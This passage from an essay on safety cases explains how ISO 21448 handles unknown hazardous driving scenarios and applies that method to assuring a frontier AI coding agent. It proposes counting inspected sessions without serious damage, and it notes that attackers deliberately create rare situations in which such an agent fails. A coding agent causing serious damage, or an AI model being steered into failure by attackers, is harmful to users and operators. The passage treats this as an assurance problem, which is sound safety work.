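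ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals more directly with unidentified hazards. It covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, for example because a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

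Manufacturers deal with known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the car or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones with methods such as long road tests and simulations that combine conditions at random. Once they find one, they can deal with it the same way. They also set a criterion for how much risk may remain and a target for the testing needed as evidence that the car meets it. After the cars are on sale, they keep watching for new scenarios.

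A manufacturer can therefore release a car without claiming to have found every dangerous scenario, but it must show that the ones it has missed are rare enough. The European building standard, by contrast, also lets engineers limit how far damage spreads from an unspecified cause. Both approaches are forms of the weak version, and a safety case can use them together.

Barrett and colleagues point out that established standards for cars and aircraft specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires, and that frontier AI has no equivalent. The company with the coding agent could still use ISO 21448's method for common harms by setting a target number of inspected sessions without serious damage. Those sessions would have to resemble the ones its future customers will run, and the count would have to restart whenever the supplier changed the model. Meeting the target would also provide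 little evidence of safety against attackers, who look for the rare situations in which the agent fails and create them on purpose.
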